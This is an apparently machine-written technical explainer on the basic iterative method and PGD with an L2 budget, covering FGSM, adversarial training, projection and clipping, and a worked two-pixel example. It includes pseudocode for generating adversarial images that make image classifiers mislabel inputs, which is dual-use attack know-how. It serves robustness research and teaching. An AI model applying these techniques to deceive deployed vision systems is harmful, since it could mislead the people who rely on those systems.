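# The basic iterative method with an L2 budget: how adversarial and fooling images are made and what they show about learnt features

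## Adversarial images, fooling images and the gradient of the input

The basic iterative method (BIM) alters an image so that a neural network mislabels it. It changes the pixel values in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit, called the budget. With an L2 budget, the limit applies to the ordinary geometric length of the change. Researchers use the method to attack image classifiers, to train more resistant ones, and to study which patterns a classifier responds to.

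The method can turn a photograph of a dog into an adversarial image, which still looks like the same dog to people but which the network classifies as an ostrich. It can also turn random noise into a fooling image, which the network classifies as an ostrich with high confidence although people see nothing recognisable in it. The method makes both using the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels.

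### From pixels to a loss and back

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 = 784 of them. A picture from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, has 150,528. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and ends with one score $S_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

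$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the right answer. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log P_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and ostrich give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the picture shows a dog, the loss is about 0.41.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. Backpropagation makes this efficient by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, so that a single pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Continuing the chain rule back to the input, with the weights held fixed, gives $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly.

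Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used input gradients to look inside a trained network. Near a given image $I_0$ they replaced the score of a class by a linear function,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

so that every pixel has a weight of its own. The size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class, and one backward pass gives them all. An attacker needs the same numbers with their signs left on. The approximation is local, though. Far enough from $I_0$ the network has a different $w$.

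### Two kinds of image

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that a network misclassifies after an imperceptible change, and fooling examples as inputs that people cannot recognise but the network classifies with high confidence. The name "fooling images" comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014).

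An adversarial image and a fooling image can produce the same output, such as "ostrich, 99%". They differ in where the search began and what a person sees at the end. If a change turns a 3 into something that people also read as a 7, the result is neither adversarial nor fooling, because the network's answer is correct. The budget is meant to exclude such cases, but it does so only as well as its formula for the size of a change matches human perception.

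### Measuring the change

Two formulas are in common use. For a change $\delta$ to $n$ pixel values,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is the length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, an image of three pixels could be changed by (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) or by (0.04, −0.04, 0.04). The L2 norms of these changes are nearly equal, 0.070 and 0.069, but their L∞ norms are 0.06 and 0.04. An L2 budget of 0.07 allows both changes, while an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows only the second.

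The change that raises the loss most also depends on the norm. Suppose the gradient of the loss at this image is (0.6, −0.3, 0.2). To first order, the loss rises by the dot product of the gradient and the change, which is 0.049 for the uneven change and 0.044 for the even one. The uneven change is the gradient scaled to length 0.07, and it raises the loss more than any other change of that length. The even change keeps only the signs of the gradient, and it is the best change under an L∞ budget of 0.04. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. Under an L2 budget $\varepsilon$, the best small change lies along the gradient and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. Under an L∞ budget $\varepsilon$, it follows the signs of the gradient and raises the loss by $\varepsilon$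 times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

Budgets in the two norms are not comparable as numbers. Changing all $n$ values by the same amount $t$ gives an L∞ norm of $t$ and an L2 norm of $t\sqrt{n}$. For the 224 × 224 colour photograph, a change of 1/255 everywhere (the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store) has an L2 norm of about 1.5. A change with the same L2 norm, confined to a single black pixel, would turn it nearly white. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the L∞ norm because it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to an equal change across the whole picture, which people do not see as equal. They prefer L2, partly because the direction of attack is then the gradient itself.

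### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$, in the L2 norm, that would make the network label $x + r$ as $l$ while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. They set no budget for the size of $r$. They could not solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$ with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, and searched over the constant $c$ for a solution that the network put in class $l$.

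It worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, an early and influential ImageNet network, classified them as ostriches. The average distortion, measured as the L2 norm of the change divided by $\sqrt{n}$, was 0.0065. This is roughly the typical change per pixel value, and it equals less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

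The comparison with random noise is more telling. For two small MNIST networks, adversarial changes with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors. Even when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, the networks classified about half of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore mattered far more than its size in these tests.

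The same direction also affects other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial images made for a network from one half caused an error rate of 5.9% on a network from the other half, against 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they magnified the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. The effect is weaker on the second network but still clear, which is hard to explain as an accident of a single training run. They guessed that adversarial images fill tiny "pockets" of very low probability, scattered everywhere among ordinary images much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. They did not explain why training should produce these pockets.

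### One step is often enough

If wrong answers lay in tiny pockets, finding them ought to take a careful search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one crude step will do. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once, throws away everything except the signs, and moves every pixel value by the same amount:

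$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network (a type of deep network in use at the time) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change is easy to see, but the digits stay legible. On ImageNet, a change with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which nobody can see, altered the label the network gave a photograph. Dividing the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign gives the L2 version of the method, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as "Fast Gradient L2".

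Their explanation starts from a linear score, $w^\top x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image alters the score by $w^\top\eta$. If $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, the change to each pixel value raises the score, and the total rise is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixel values. As an invented but reasonable example, take 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1/255 to each value. The score rises by 5.9, enough to multiply the odds in favour of a class by about 365. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.015, even though each value changes by just as much.

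Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to have adversarial images, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. When they moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction, the network's scores followed nearly straight line segments. The wrong labels held over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, which is evidence against the view that adversarial images lie in small, isolated pockets. The same reasoning applies to fooling images, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data.

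### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin found the formal argument unconvincing because it includes the growth of $w^\top\eta$ with the number of pixels but leaves out the growth of $w^\top x$. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the original signal also grows in proportion to $n$, and the ratio of disturbance to signal stays the same. To check this, they trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which is about fifty times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so enlarging the digits had not made them easier to disturb.

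Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without any adversarial images. In both classes the left half of the picture is noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, and following its gradient fades the right half from black through grey to white, so people change their answer when the classifier does. Linearity alone therefore does not produce adversarial images. They proposed that the boundary between classes may tilt until it lies very close to the data, along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy. In one of their examples, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, rotating the boundary through most of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

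The effect of image size depends largely on what happens to the weights as images grow. The original signal grows as fast as the disturbance if the image lines up with the weights, as a digit does with a template of itself. A deep network starts from random weights, which line up with no particular image, and standard practice gives the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The signal then stays about constant, while the aligned disturbance grows as $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this $\sqrt{n}$ rule for a wide class of untrained networks. They then tested it on trained networks by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side. Accuracy did not depend on the size, and vulnerability rose roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. So the argument from dimension holds in a weaker form for ordinarily trained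 deep networks, but the enlarged digits show that it does not hold for all classifiers.

How linear the networks are is less settled. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with changes too small to see, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even against attacks of many steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along a line between two inputs, and they report that several networks violate the core assumption of the linear explanation. Both findings can be true, because the gradient may be an excellent guide over a short distance and a poor one across a whole budget. FGSM's results on ImageNet fit that reading. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives an error rate of 63 to 69% for all budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps out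 of 255, so a budget sixteen times larger gained little.

### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to put adversarial images into the training data, with their correct labels, and to keep making new ones as the weights change. This is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and cut their maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size achieved next to nothing, with errors of 86% and 90%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in its now familiar form,

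$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{S}$ for the changes that the budget allows. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, which they carried out in many small steps where FGSM takes one, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever images the attack finds. A network trained to resist attack in this way is a robust network, and one trained on ordinary images alone is a standard network. "Robust" is always relative to a norm and a budget: the training objective covers the changes in $\mathcal{S}$ and promises nothing about larger ones.

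## The algorithm, step by step

FGSM takes a single step as large as the budget allows, using one gradient that may be inaccurate over that distance. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) divided this step into many small ones and computed a new gradient before each. They called this the basic iterative method and defined it for the L∞ norm. The L2 version followed a year later and differs in the direction of each step and in how it enforces the budget.

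### Sign steps inside a box

The original method starts from the unaltered image $x$ and repeats one update:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big\}$$

Kurakin and colleagues kept pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and set $\alpha = 1$, so each step moves a value up or down by one brightness level. Clipping treats each value separately. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a value that began at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and clipping moves any value outside that range to the nearer end. A value that began at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255, because clipping also keeps values within the valid range for an image.

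"Adversarial examples in the physical world" sets the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which gives 5 steps for $\varepsilon = 4$, 10 for 8, 20 for 16 and 36 for 32. A pixel value that moves one level at a time needs $\varepsilon$ steps to reach the edge of its allowed range, so this rule of thumb provides a few extra steps while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

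Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3, a Google image classifier. The basic iterative method fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at every budget below 48, beyond which it stopped improving. A large FGSM step covers the picture with coarse noise that makes it unrecognisable even to people, while the iterative method made finer changes that left the content visible. Some pixel values go up in one step and down in a later one, so the final image does not always lie at the edge of the budget.

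The finer changes made by the basic iterative method were more fragile than those made by FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photographs, using 102 randomly chosen images for each attack and a budget of 16 levels. Of the images that had fooled the network before printing, it classified 12.5% correctly from the photographs for FGSM and 40.4% for the basic iterative method. The basic iterative method still reduced accuracy on the photographs from 72.9% for clean images to 49.0% for adversarial ones.

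They then repeated the test with images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. The FGSM images survived better than before, with only 5.1% reverting to the correct class. But 60.0% of the images made with the basic iterative method reverted, although one would expect high-confidence images to survive better. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative method reaches such high confidence by coordinating pixel values so precisely that a camera destroys the pattern. The sample of 102 images is small, but FGSM images also held up best when the team blurred, compressed or added noise to 1,000 images on a computer.

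### The best step under each norm

The sign in the update comes from the norm. Write $g$ for the gradient at the current image. For a small step $d$,

$$L(x_k + d) \approx L(x_k) + g^\top d$$

so the best step of a given size is the one that makes $g^\top d$ largest. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) define the step in this way for any set of allowed changes. The answer for each norm follows from a textbook inequality, as Chan (2020) shows in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*.

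Suppose first that no value may change by more than $\alpha$. Then

$$g^\top d = \sum_i g_i d_i \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|d_i| \;\le\; \alpha \sum_i |g_i|$$

The first inequality becomes an equality when every $d_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, and the second when every $|d_i|$ equals $\alpha$ (wherever $g_i$ is not zero). Setting $d = \alpha\,\text{sign}(g)$ meets both conditions. An L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so each can change by the full $\alpha$ without reducing how much the others can change.

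Now suppose that the step may have an L2 length of at most $\alpha$. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$g^\top d = \|g\|_2\,\|d\|_2 \cos\theta \;\le\; \alpha\,\|g\|_2$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when $d$ has the full length $\alpha$ and points the same way as the gradient, which gives

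$$d = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Here the pixels share one allowance, and the best division of it gives each pixel a change in proportion to its gradient.

Using the wrong step for the norm wastes some of the budget. A sign step of L2 length $\alpha$ raises the linearised loss by $\alpha\|g\|_1/\sqrt{n}$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If those entries follow a bell curve around zero, this is about 80% of the increase from a normalised gradient step. If 1% of the pixel values carry nearly all of the gradient in equal shares, it is about 10%. The difference can also be visible. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked models that predict brain responses to pictures. They remark that an L2 change can appear to concentrate on the salient parts of a picture,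 while an L∞ change spreads over all of it.

### The L2 update

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, put the normalised gradient into the iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Project}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_k + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\|_2}\right\}$$

The images within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of the original form a ball around it, and the projection brings a point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside. If $\delta$ is the total change from the original image, the projection replaces it by

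$$\delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

The projection leaves a change $\delta$ as it is if it is within the budget, and otherwise scales it down to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. The scaled-down change is the nearest allowed point to $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, any change $u$ in the ball is at least $\|\delta\|_2 - \|u\|_2 \ge \|\delta\|_2 - \varepsilon$ away from $\delta$, and the scaled-down change is exactly $\|\delta\|_2 - \varepsilon$ away.

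Rescaling shrinks the change at every altered pixel, while clipping to a box affects only the values that have gone too far. Once the total change has reached length $\varepsilon$, changing one pixel further therefore reduces the changes already made to the others. Early changes that no longer raise the loss fade over the following steps, and more of the budget goes to the pixels where the current gradient is large.

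For CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues used a step size of $\alpha = 20$ and budgets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the 0–255 scale. On a 0–1 scale, the step is 0.078 and the budgets range from 0.078 to 0.31. A sign step that changes all 3,072 values by one level has an L2 length of about 55, nearly three times their L2 step. At the smallest budget, the first step already reaches the surface of the ball, and every later step moves along it.

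Changes of this size can be lost when the image is saved. An L2 change of 20, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by 0.36 of a brightness level, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round that to zero. A real gradient is uneven, so some changes survive the rounding. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) mentions attacks that fool a network accepting 32-bit input but whose whole change is lost in this rounding.

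### Untargeted and targeted losses

The update above is untargeted: it raises the loss of the correct class $y$ and leaves open which wrong class takes over. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient can be written in terms of the class scores:

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_{k \ne y} P_k\,(\nabla_x S_k - \nabla_x S_y)$$

Each term raises the score of one wrong class and lowers the score of the correct class, weighted by the probability $P_k$ that the network currently assigns to the wrong class. The attack therefore tends to push towards wrong classes that already have a relatively high probability. With ImageNet's thousand classes, this often produces uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

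A targeted attack chooses a wrong class $t$ and goes down the gradient of its loss:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Project}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_k - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k, t)\|_2}\right\}$$

The targeted version differs from the untargeted one only in the sign of the step and the label used. To get more interesting mistakes, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class that the network considered least likely for the original image. In their L∞ tests, this version caused most images to be misclassified even at small budgets. In the random sample for the printing experiment, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 16$ was 1.0%, compared with 28.4% for the untargeted version. It was also the most fragile of their attacks, and 72.2% of the images that had fooled the network no longer did so when printed and photographed.

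Targeted attacks are better at making the network wrong, although their goal is harder. This may be partly because an untargeted attack can end in a class similar to the correct one, where a small disturbance or a few more steps restores the correct label. None of these attacks guarantees a misclassification. They raise or lower a loss as far as they can within the budget, and Chan calls them max-loss attacks to distinguish them from the search for the smallest change that succeeds.

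### When the gradient almost vanishes

Dividing by the length of the gradient keeps the steps equally long however flat the loss is, but it fails if the gradient is zero. Programs therefore add a small constant to the denominator. The PyTorch attack library torchattacks adds $10^{-10}$, and McNeal and Ratan Murty add a small constant in the projection as well.

The untargeted loss is most likely to cause trouble at the start. If the network is nearly certain of the correct class, all the weights $P_k$ in the sum above are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Suppose a network has two classes and the difference $s$ between their scores has a gradient of length 5. The gradient of the loss then has length $5/(1+e^s)$. With the constant $10^{-10}$, a score difference of 20 still gives a step of 99% of $\alpha$. At a difference of 25 the step falls to 41%, and at 30 to less than half a percent,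 so the image hardly changes. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might mistake this for robustness.

Targeted attacks avoid this problem at the start, because the gradient of the target's loss is large while the network gives the target a low probability, and vanishes only once the attack has succeeded. Another remedy is to leave out the softmax and use the scores directly, for instance by increasing the highest wrong score minus the correct one. Mądry and colleagues tried such a loss on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Thirty steps reduced its accuracy to 46.8%, while twenty steps with the cross-entropy loss reduced it to 45.8%, so the cross-entropy gradient was good enough on that network. If the gradient is exactly zero at the original image, rescaling the loss cannot help, and the attack needs a different starting point, such as a random one.

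### Keeping the pixels valid

The L2 ball can extend beyond the range of valid pixel values. For example, a gradient step may increase the value of a pixel that is already white. The method therefore needs a second operation that clips each value to the range from 0 to 1.

Clipping after the projection never breaks the budget. Each original pixel value lies within the valid range, so clipping an out-of-range value moves it towards the original and shortens the change. Clipping before the projection also keeps the final values in range, because the projection moves the image along a straight line towards the original, and every point on a line between two valid images is valid. The two orders give different images, though, and in general neither is the nearest image that satisfies both conditions.

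Suppose two pixels have values (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.25 and the proposed change is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Projection halves the change to (0.15, 0.20), and clipping then reduces it to (0.10, 0.20), because the first pixel cannot go above 1. The result has length 0.224, which leaves some of the budget unused. Clipping first gives (0.10, 0.40), which projection then shortens to (0.061, 0.243). This uses the whole budget but changes the first pixel by less than the allowed 0.10. The closest change to the proposed one that stays within both the budget and the pixel range is (0.10, 0.229).

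Repeated steps make up for most of the loss. If the gradient keeps pointing in the same direction and $\alpha$ is 0.1, projecting and then clipping at each step brings the change to about (0.10, 0.221), with length 0.242. torchattacks does it this way. McNeal and Ratan Murty clip only once, after the last step. This is simpler, but the attack can use part of its budget on values outside the range, which the final clipping removes. The model's gradients also come from images that could not exist. The difference should matter most for pictures such as MNIST digits, where most of the background is pure black and can only get brighter.

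### The complete procedure

With these details in place, the L2 method for an image with values between 0 and 1 is:

```
given: image x, correct class y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

x_adv = x
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of L(x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    # for a targeted attack on class t:
    # g = -(gradient of L(x_adv, t) with respect to x_adv)

    x_adv = x_adv + α * g / (length(g) + 1e-10)

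    δ = x_adv - x
    if length(δ) > ε:
        δ = δ * ε / length(δ)

    x_adv = clip(x + δ, 0, 1)
return x_adv
```

Here `length` is the L2 norm over all pixels and colour channels of one image. A program that attacks many images at once must compute it separately for each image; otherwise an image with a large gradient would shorten the steps of the others. The change $\delta$ is always the difference from the original image. Measuring it from the previous step would limit each step but not the total change.

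Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as one. The procedure runs for all $T$ steps even if the network gives a wrong answer after the second step, because the goal is a high loss rather than just a wrong answer.

### Two pixels by hand

Consider a classifier for pictures of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, with the score

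$$s = 3a - 4b$$

which is positive for the true class and negative for the other. The image (0.6, 0.2) has a score of $1.8 - 0.8 = 1$. The gradient of the score is $(3, -4)$, with length 5, so the boundary $s = 0$ lies $1/5 = 0.2$ away. The loss rises as the score falls. Its normalised gradient therefore points the opposite way, along $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

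Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The first step adds $(-0.06, 0.08)$ and gives the image (0.54, 0.28), with a score of 0.5. The second gives (0.48, 0.36), which is on the boundary. The third would give (0.42, 0.44) and a score of $-0.5$, but the total change would then be $(-0.18, 0.24)$, which has length 0.3. The projection multiplies this change by $0.25/0.3$ and gives $(-0.15, 0.20)$. The image is now (0.45, 0.40), with a score of $-0.25$. A fourth step moves the image out of the ball in the same direction, and the projection returns it to the same point.

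A single step of length 0.25 from the original image also reaches (0.45, 0.40). On a linear model the gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so recomputing it at each step has no benefit.

### When the gradient turns

One extra unit is enough to change this. Let the score be

$$s = 3a - 4b + 4\max(0,\, b - 0.3)$$

The last term is a rectified linear unit, the most common nonlinear component of image classifiers. It is zero until $b$ reaches 0.3 and then cancels the effect of brightening the second pixel any further. Below 0.3 the model is the same as before, so the image (0.6, 0.2) has the same score and gradient. Above 0.3 the gradient of the score is $(3, 0)$.

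| Step | Linear model: image | Score | Model with the extra unit: image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.20) | 1.00 | (0.60, 0.20) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.28) | 0.50 | (0.54, 0.28) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.00 | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.24 |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.40) | −0.25 | (0.398, 0.347) | −0.01 |
| 4 | (0.45, 0.40) | −0.25 | (0.375, 0.309) | −0.07 |
| 5 | (0.45, 0.40) | −0.25 | (0.363, 0.280) | −0.03 |
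| Single step of 0.25 | (0.45, 0.40) | −0.25 | (0.45, 0.40) | 0.15 |

The single step fails on the second model. It follows the first gradient all the way, and the last part of its change to $b$ does not help. It would need a budget of 0.33 to cross the boundary in that direction, though the nearest point of the boundary is only 0.22 away. The iterative method moves in the same direction for two steps. At the third, brightening $b$ no longer helps, so the method darkens $a$ instead. The projection then shrinks the earlier change to $b$, which frees part of the budget for $a$, and the score becomes negative.

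After the fourth step the method overshoots. The projection moves $b$ back below 0.3, where it affects the score again, and the score rises from −0.07 to −0.03. The lowest score within the budget is −0.087, at about (0.371, 0.300), but steps of 0.1 are too long for the method to settle there. An attacker who wants the strongest image can save the best one found so far, which the plain procedure does not do.

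Real networks have many thousands of such units, and their gradients do change direction. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, the changes made by many-step L∞ attacks became less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 levels, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. On their MNIST network, accuracy fell only from 95.6% under FGSM to 93.2% under a forty-step attack.

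The gap matters more in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large budget, the networks learnt to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to the many-step attack. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as the many-step attack, and training on them was reasonable. This agrees with the two-pixel models, which are identical until $b$ reaches 0.3.

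### BIM and PGD

Many papers call the same update projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues described repeated FGSM as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, and they started each run at a random point within the budget. The name BIM is now usually used for runs that start from the unaltered image, and PGD for runs with a random start. In the cleverhans library, by Papernot and colleagues, PGD has the same parameters as BIM plus a switch for the random start.

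Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, objects to calling this method gradient descent. He points out that the underlying method is a form of gradient ascent, and that practitioners mostly use repeated sign steps, which are a different method. Describing it as descent on the negative loss answers only the first objection. The L2 version is closer to the textbook method because it follows the gradient and changes only the step length.

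Software libraries also give the two names different default settings. In Foolbox, another attack library, L2 BIM takes 10 steps of $\varepsilon/5$ by default and starts from the original image, while L2 PGD takes 50 steps of $\varepsilon/40$ from a random start. In torchattacks, PGDL2 also has a random start, but its defaults of 10 steps and $\alpha = 0.2$ for a budget of 1 match Foolbox's BIM. The 2018 lecture notes use the name PGD for a run from the original image. Chan uses the name for an update that limits each step to the budget and clips to the valid range, but doesn't limit the total change.

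An attack's name does not fully specify it. To repeat a result, a reader also needs the norm, budget, step size, number of steps, loss and starting point. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report all of an attack's settings and the software version, because high accuracy under attack may mean only that the attack was weak.

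## Starting noise, step size and number of steps

PGD adds random noise to the photograph before its first step, so repeated runs on the same photograph take different paths. The noise and the rest of the change share one budget, and how quickly the attack recovers the part used by the noise depends on the step size and the number of steps.

### Noise in thousands of dimensions

A program can pick the starting noise uniformly from the L2 ball, so that every allowed change is equally likely. The share of the ball within a distance $r$ of the centre is $(r/\varepsilon)^d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. In two dimensions, a quarter of all starts are shorter than $\varepsilon/2$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with $d = 3{,}072$, the median start is $0.9998\varepsilon$ long, so the noise almost always uses nearly the whole budget.

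Noise of that length has only a small component in any given direction. Its squared components along $d$ perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, which is about $\varepsilon^2$, so they average $\varepsilon^2/d$ and a typical component is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. This is about $\varepsilon/55$ for CIFAR-10 and $\varepsilon/388$ for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

On a linear model, only the component of a perturbation along the gradient affects the score, so noise of length $\varepsilon$ changes the score of a CIFAR-10 picture about 1/55 as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time in the wrong direction. If the boundary lies half a budget away along the gradient, the noise would need a component in that direction 28 times its typical size to cross it. Noise alone therefore rarely changes the label, as Szegedy and colleagues had already seen on MNIST.

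### What the noise costs

Suppose the gradient points in the same direction everywhere and the noise has length $\varepsilon$ and lies at right angles to it. Let $p$ be the part of the total change that lies along the gradient, and $q$ the part that is left over from the noise, both as fractions of $\varepsilon$. The attack starts at $p = 0$ and $q = 1$. Each step adds $\alpha/\varepsilon$ to $p$, and the projection then divides both parts by the new length:

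$$(p,\,q) \;\to\; \frac{(p + \alpha/\varepsilon,\; q)}{\sqrt{(p + \alpha/\varepsilon)^2 + q^2}}$$

With $\alpha = \varepsilon/5$, the useful part $p$ is 0.20 after the first step, nearly the same as from a clean start. The difference appears in later steps, because each projection shrinks the useful part along with the noise. After five steps $p$ is 0.75, and after ten it is 0.95. An attack that starts from the photograph reaches the full $\varepsilon$ in five steps, because it stays within the budget and the projection doesn't change it.

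Once most of the change lies along the gradient, each step divides the remaining starting noise by about $1 + \alpha/\varepsilon$, which is 1.2 here. The noise falls from 0.30 of the budget after ten steps to 0.05 after twenty.

For small steps there is a convenient formula. A step adds $\alpha/\varepsilon$ to $p$ and the projection takes back the fraction $p^2$ of that, so $p$ grows by about $(1 - p^2)\,\alpha/\varepsilon$ per step. After $T$ steps this gives

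$$p \approx \tanh\!\left(\frac{T\alpha}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The total length of the steps, $T\alpha$, is what matters. If it equals the budget, a clean start just reaches the edge of the ball, while a noisy start has recovered about three quarters of the budget. If it is twice the budget, the noisy start recovers about 0.96 of the budget.

These figures help in reading the default settings of attack libraries:

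| Default setting | Start | α | Steps | Useful part at the end, for a fixed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, L2 BIM | photograph | ε/5 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Foolbox, L2 PGD | noise | ε/40 | 50 | 0.85 |
| torchattacks, PGDL2, with ε = 1 | noise | ε/5 | 10 | 0.95 |
| The same with ε = 3 and α unchanged | noise | ε/15 | 10 | 0.58 |

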